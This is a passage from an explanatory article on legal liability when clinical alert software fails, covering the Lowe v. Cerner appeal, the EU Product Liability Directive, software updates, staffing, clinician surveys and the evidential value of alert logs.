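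*Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a US federal appeal decided by the Fourth Circuit, is the most useful case for alert developers. In April 2016 a surgeon in Virginia removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnoea. At 16:34 she ordered continuous oxygen monitoring, which would have sounded an alarm if his level had dropped.

She chose "daily" and "once" from the menus in Cerner's ordering software. She did not know that "once" moved the start to 10:00 the next morning, a default the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still displayed 16:34. The real start time appeared only in a list of 30 orders, which she could sign without scrolling through. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously that night, and nurses missed a check due at about 09:00. At about 10:30 the surgeon found him unresponsive, and he was left with brain damage.

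The hospital and the surgeon's employer settled. Taylor's grandmother then sued Cerner for $50 million, and in 2020 a trial judge dismissed the case. Yeary (2020), on a blog about drug and device law, set out the facts that most favour Cerner: the hospital had configured the software to meet its own needs and had used it for six years before the injury.

Two of the three appeal judges disagreed and sent the case back for trial. Cerner had built in the misleading start time, and the hospital could not change it. The judges also held that an injury can have several legal causes, so the grandmother did not have to rule out mistakes by the surgeon, the nurses or the hospital. To escape liability by blaming them, Cerner would have to prove that its own negligence had not contributed "in the slightest degree". A doctor elsewhere had complained in 2009 that the software delayed a patient's medicine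 until the next day, which gave Cerner reason to warn other users.

The decision is not binding on other courts, and it did not find Cerner liable. Causation was also unusually simple, because both sides accepted that continuous monitoring would have prevented the injury. American law remains unclear on whether software is a product, though most decisions up to 2023 suggested that it is not, according to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023). Even so, a hospital's mistakes may not protect an alert developer from liability.

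### What if the facts were different?

#### The message never arrived

If the 02:00 alert never reached the nurse's phone, she could not have breached a duty to answer it, though she might still have to explain any routine checks she missed. Responsibility for the undelivered alert would depend on where the message stopped. If the hospital's wireless network was down and nobody was monitoring it, the hospital would be the obvious defendant. If the developer's software had stopped sending messages and raised no warning, the family would have a strong claim that the product was defective.

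The family may not know which of these happened, but under the EU directive a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the family has a plausible claim. If the developer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. It must presume the same if the family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the developer's. A developer whose software fails silently when a hospital network goes down may therefore share the blame for the network fault.

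#### An update had changed the threshold

Suppose the developer had raised the threshold in an update three days earlier, so the alert came at 04:00 instead of 02:00. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product was sold, but the directive removes this defence for software updates within the developer's control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product stays within that control for as long as the developer can update it. One late alert does not prove a defect, and the developer could still argue that the new threshold was reasonable because it prevented many false alarms.

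The hospital might have raised the alert threshold itself, and Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* warns that a business that reconfigures a product may take on the manufacturer's liability. However, the directive applies this only to substantial modifications. Where safety law does not define a substantial modification, the change must fall outside the manufacturer's original risk assessment and create or increase a danger. Choosing a threshold from a range the developer offers would probably not qualify, though the choice could still be negligent.

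Both organisations may also have followed the rules without anyone telling the clinician that the software had changed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes an invented case in which software helps doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After eight months of use, the developer retrains the model to suit upgraded scanners and adjusts its threshold. Overall accuracy improves slightly, so the change does not require a new regulatory assessment. But the software now handles some older patients differently, and the pattern of overnight alerts changes.

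Four days later, a registrar who doesn't know that the software has changed keeps a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The developer can show that its product stayed within the approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system was installed, but neither can show that the registrar knew how the software had changed.

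Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for deciding when to tell users about an update. The developer records a set of measures when the system is installed and repeats them after each update. One simple version adds up the changes, and the developer must inform users if the total exceeds a limit, ε:

|m₁(new) − m₁(old)| + |m₂(new) − m₂(old)| + … > ε

Suppose an update lowers sensitivity from 75% to 74% and raises the positive predictive value from 15% to 17%. The total change is 0.03, so a limit of 0.05 would not require a notice. But if the share of patients aged over 75 who trigger an alert at night also falls from 20% to 12%, the total rises to 0.11. The rule therefore works only if someone measures what changed. The developer also has a reason to choose a high limit, although under this scheme it would have to record its decision not to tell users and answer for it later.

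The notice would appear in the software, and a record would show who had acknowledged it. This would close the gap in the stroke case, but it could also shift blame unfairly. A registrar who dismisses the notice at 03:00 to reach a patient's scan would be recorded as having known about the change. Hospitals should also explain important updates at handover, when staff have time to ask questions.

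#### A patient at home knew that nobody was watching

Suppose instead that the patient was at home on a Friday night, and his clinic had told him that nobody would look at his readings until Monday. His app showed a red result and an instruction to phone a helpline, but he did not phone, and he died.

A clear warning gives the clinic a good defence, because it never promised to watch the patient at night. In *Remote Patient Monitoring*, written for a US malpractice insurer, Boisvert advises practices to have a written policy for alerts outside working hours and on holidays, and to get patients' informed consent. The defence is much weaker if the clinic knew that the patient became confused when ill, or gave him the warning in a language he could not read. It would be weaker still if the app had told him that his care team had been notified.

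Under the directive, the developer could not rely on the warning to exclude its liability for a defective app, although the instructions affect how much safety a user is entitled to expect. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but it would be harsh to count a failure to phone as a fault when infection had made the patient too confused to do it.

### Can a contract make the hospital pay?

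A developer may want a contract in which the hospital accepts responsibility for every clinical decision and agrees to reimburse the developer for any claim. Under the directive, such a clause cannot limit what the developer owes an injured patient. But if a court ordered the developer to pay a family €1 million, the clause might let the developer recover the whole amount from the hospital, even though the software was defective. Whether a court would enforce the clause depends on national law.

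It would be fairer to divide the cost according to who controlled the part that failed. The developer would pay for software faults and unannounced updates, and the hospital for gaps in the rota and missing backups. Matheson recommends establishing who can change each safety-critical digital part, who reviews its performance and who decides when to fix it, and writing contracts that support this division. The hospital should also insist on access to the developer's logs, because without them it may be unable to prove that the software was at fault.

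Hospitals in the EU should not expect the directive to settle their own liability, because it covers products and leaves claims about staffing or a nurse's care to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The product rules may also take effect at different times in different countries. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted the necessary law, and ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. Mondaq adds that an update or substantial modification after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules.

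The UK is considering a similar change. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

### Many hands, and the last person in the chain

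In the surgical patient's case, a manager wrote the rota, an IT team left the alert with one recipient, a developer made backup recipients optional, and a nurse did not answer. Each can truthfully say that the patient would not have died without somebody else's decision. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of many hands.

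One answer is to hold the clinician responsible, because only someone who can examine the patient can decide what that patient needs. Boisvert tells practitioners that they are "ultimately responsible" for diagnosis and treatment, whatever the software recommends. Judge Wilkinson, who dissented in the Cerner case, called it a "many hands" case and blamed the staff closest to the patient. Hospital staff had not acted on a second, handwritten order for oxygen monitoring, had missed a check of Taylor's vital signs, and had not questioned a start time that conflicted with other orders. On this view, clinicians who can blame the software will be less careful. The argument is strong when a nurse dismisses an alert without looking at the patient, but weak when the nurse is busy doing chest compressions.

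The hospital, however, decides how much a nurse has to do. *Vital signs vs. dollar signs* (NBC News, 2023) reports that one person may watch 80 patients' heart monitors in some hospitals owned by HCA, a large US chain. Only the hospital can hire a second technician, and it can see from its own records how often alerts go unanswered. It is therefore the only party that could have provided a backup for the surgical patient before he needed one.

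The developer often knows things that neither the nurse nor the hospital can see. Cerner had received the 2009 complaint, but the surgeon in Virginia had not heard of it. Similarly, an intensive care unit in Bern tested BEACON, a model that predicts organ failure. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, found that the model's risk estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as a patient's last laboratory result aged from under two hours to over 22. It fell even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A nurse would have taken the falling score as good news, but it meant that nobody had tested the patient recently.

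Wilkinson objected that holding developers liable for users' mistakes could discourage products that make patients safer. He pointed out that staff had used Cerner's software for six years without a similar accident. This is a reasonable argument against making developers pay for every death that follows an alert, but it does not excuse a developer that knows about a dangerous fault and doesn't warn its customers.

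In practice, the staff member responsible for responding to the alarm may be the first to be blamed. ECRI's *Telemetry* (2014) describes a hospital that dismissed a nurse after he turned off the alarms of a patient who later died. He told a hearing that the alarms "were always going off", even when patients were well. Turning them off was dangerous, and he was already on a final warning for other reasons. But dismissing him would not have made the alarms more accurate.

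At Mission Hospital in North Carolina, a patient pulled an emergency cord in a bathroom and staff found him with no heartbeat. Evans, a local journalist, reports one nurse's estimate that staff took 12 to 15 minutes to respond. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HCA urged to boost staffing at Mission Health after patient death*, the hospital dismissed one member of staff, while a nurse from another unit blamed a staffing crisis. Although the patient raised this alarm himself, the question of who should have been free to answer it also applies to automated alerts.

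*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses two conditions for holding someone accountable for a decision: control over it and awareness of its consequences. The surgical patient's nurse had no control over being the only recipient, and she may not have known that the alert would go to nobody else. Bagave and colleagues argue for joint accountability, in which everyone involved explains their own part, partly to avoid scapegoating. This is a sensible way to investigate a death, but unless the investigation names a person responsible for each correction, everyone may accept some blame without anyone fixing the rota.

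#### How clinicians divide responsibility

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI that prescribes drugs on its own. Three-quarters were physicians, and most came from one university hospital system. In each of four scenarios, the AI prescribed a new drug and the patient had a serious reaction. Respondents rated from 0 to 5 how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient were.

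In two scenarios, the AI acted alone and did not show the clinician its confidence level. In the other two, it referred the case to the clinician with its confidence level, and the clinician agreed with the AI and recorded why. The AI's confidence was low in one scenario of each pair and high in the other.

On average, respondents gave the three organisations more responsibility than the two individuals in all four scenarios. The evidence for this gap was weakest when the AI had low confidence and the clinician agreed anyway (p = 0.017, compared with p < 0.001 in the other three). When the AI acted alone, respondents held its developer slightly more responsible if the AI had been confident (by 0.29 points). Respondents gave patients the lowest ratings in every scenario, although the patients had consented to the use of AI.

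The averages understate how much responsibility respondents assigned to clinicians, because LaRocco and colleagues averaged the clinician's rating with the patient's, which was always low. If respondents gave the clinician 4, the patient 1 and each organisation 3, the organisations would average 3 and the clinician and patient together 2.5, even though the clinician had the highest rating. The results for the scenarios in which a clinician reviewed the case therefore do not show that respondents would treat the clinician leniently. The respondents were also judging people like themselves, and many of their written comments expressed fear that clinicians would be blamed unfairly.

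The survey applies only partly to alerts. When the AI never consulted the clinician, respondents placed most of the responsibility elsewhere, and that clinician is in much the same position as a nurse whose message never arrived. A clinician who reviews a case and agrees with the AI is more like a nurse who checks a patient and wrongly decides that all is well. No scenario involved someone who received a warning but was too busy to act, and none included information about staffing or backups. The survey also measured opinions about responsibility, which a court would not have to follow. A better test for alerts would describe the surgical patient's death to nurses, doctors and patients, and vary whether the hospital had provided a backup.

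### What can the logs prove?

After the surgical patient's death, the logs would probably matter more as evidence than anyone's memory. Each entry in these invented logs is enough to answer one question but leaves another open.

| Record | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent at 02:00:04, with the software version and threshold | The software detected the danger | Whether the message reached anyone |
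| Delivered to the nurse's phone at 02:00:06 | The network and phone were working | Whether she saw it |
| No acknowledgement | Nobody accepted the alert in the software | Whether someone went to the bed without pressing a button |
| Another patient's resuscitation, 01:55 to 02:40 | Why the nurse did not come | Whether she could have asked a colleague |
| Alert settings with no second recipient | The hospital had no automatic backup | Whether a backup would have saved him |

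Without the delivery record, the hospital and the nurse could dispute whether she ignored the message or never received it. A missing acknowledgement looks like carelessness without the resuscitation record. Investigators need the records together, with their clocks matched, because a phone system running five minutes slow could make a prompt response look late.

The software version matters if an update may have contributed to the harm. An ordinary patient record might contain only the score, so nobody could later work out whether an older version would have sent the alert sooner. Noori and colleagues' logging system, MedLog, records the model version, the data it received, its output, and any feedback or outcome that staff can link to it. It creates an entry even if the model fails to produce a result.

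The labels in an alert log can mislead about whether a clinician responded. When researchers used MedLog with a tetanus alert in Vietnam, the software counted an alert as "handled" if a clinician interacted with it on the screen, and as "ignored" otherwise. If a nurse saw the alert and ran straight to the patient, it would still be counted as "ignored". A lawyer could use that label against the nurse in court, so "no response on screen" would be safer.

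People can also alter or lose records. The young man in Philadelphia claimed that a nurse had changed his medical record and that the hospital had concealed this. A separate log that ward staff cannot edit makes such changes easier to detect. Traces from heart and oxygen monitors also need to be preserved. VA OIG's *Failures by Telemetry Medical Instrument Technicians and Leaders’ Response* (2024), an inspection of a veterans' health system in Colorado, notes that staff can print oxygen traces or save them electronically for the patient's record. If staff have to remember to save a trace, it may be missing when they were busiest.

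Hospitals and developers also need to keep logs for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. Under the EU directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The claim must also fall within ten years of when the product was first sold or used, though this limit can be 25 years if the injury takes a long time to appear. MedLog allows hospitals to save storage by keeping only a sample of the detailed records, which is reasonable for studying how a model performs. But hospitals should keep the full record of every alert that nobody acknowledged and every alert that came before a death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care.
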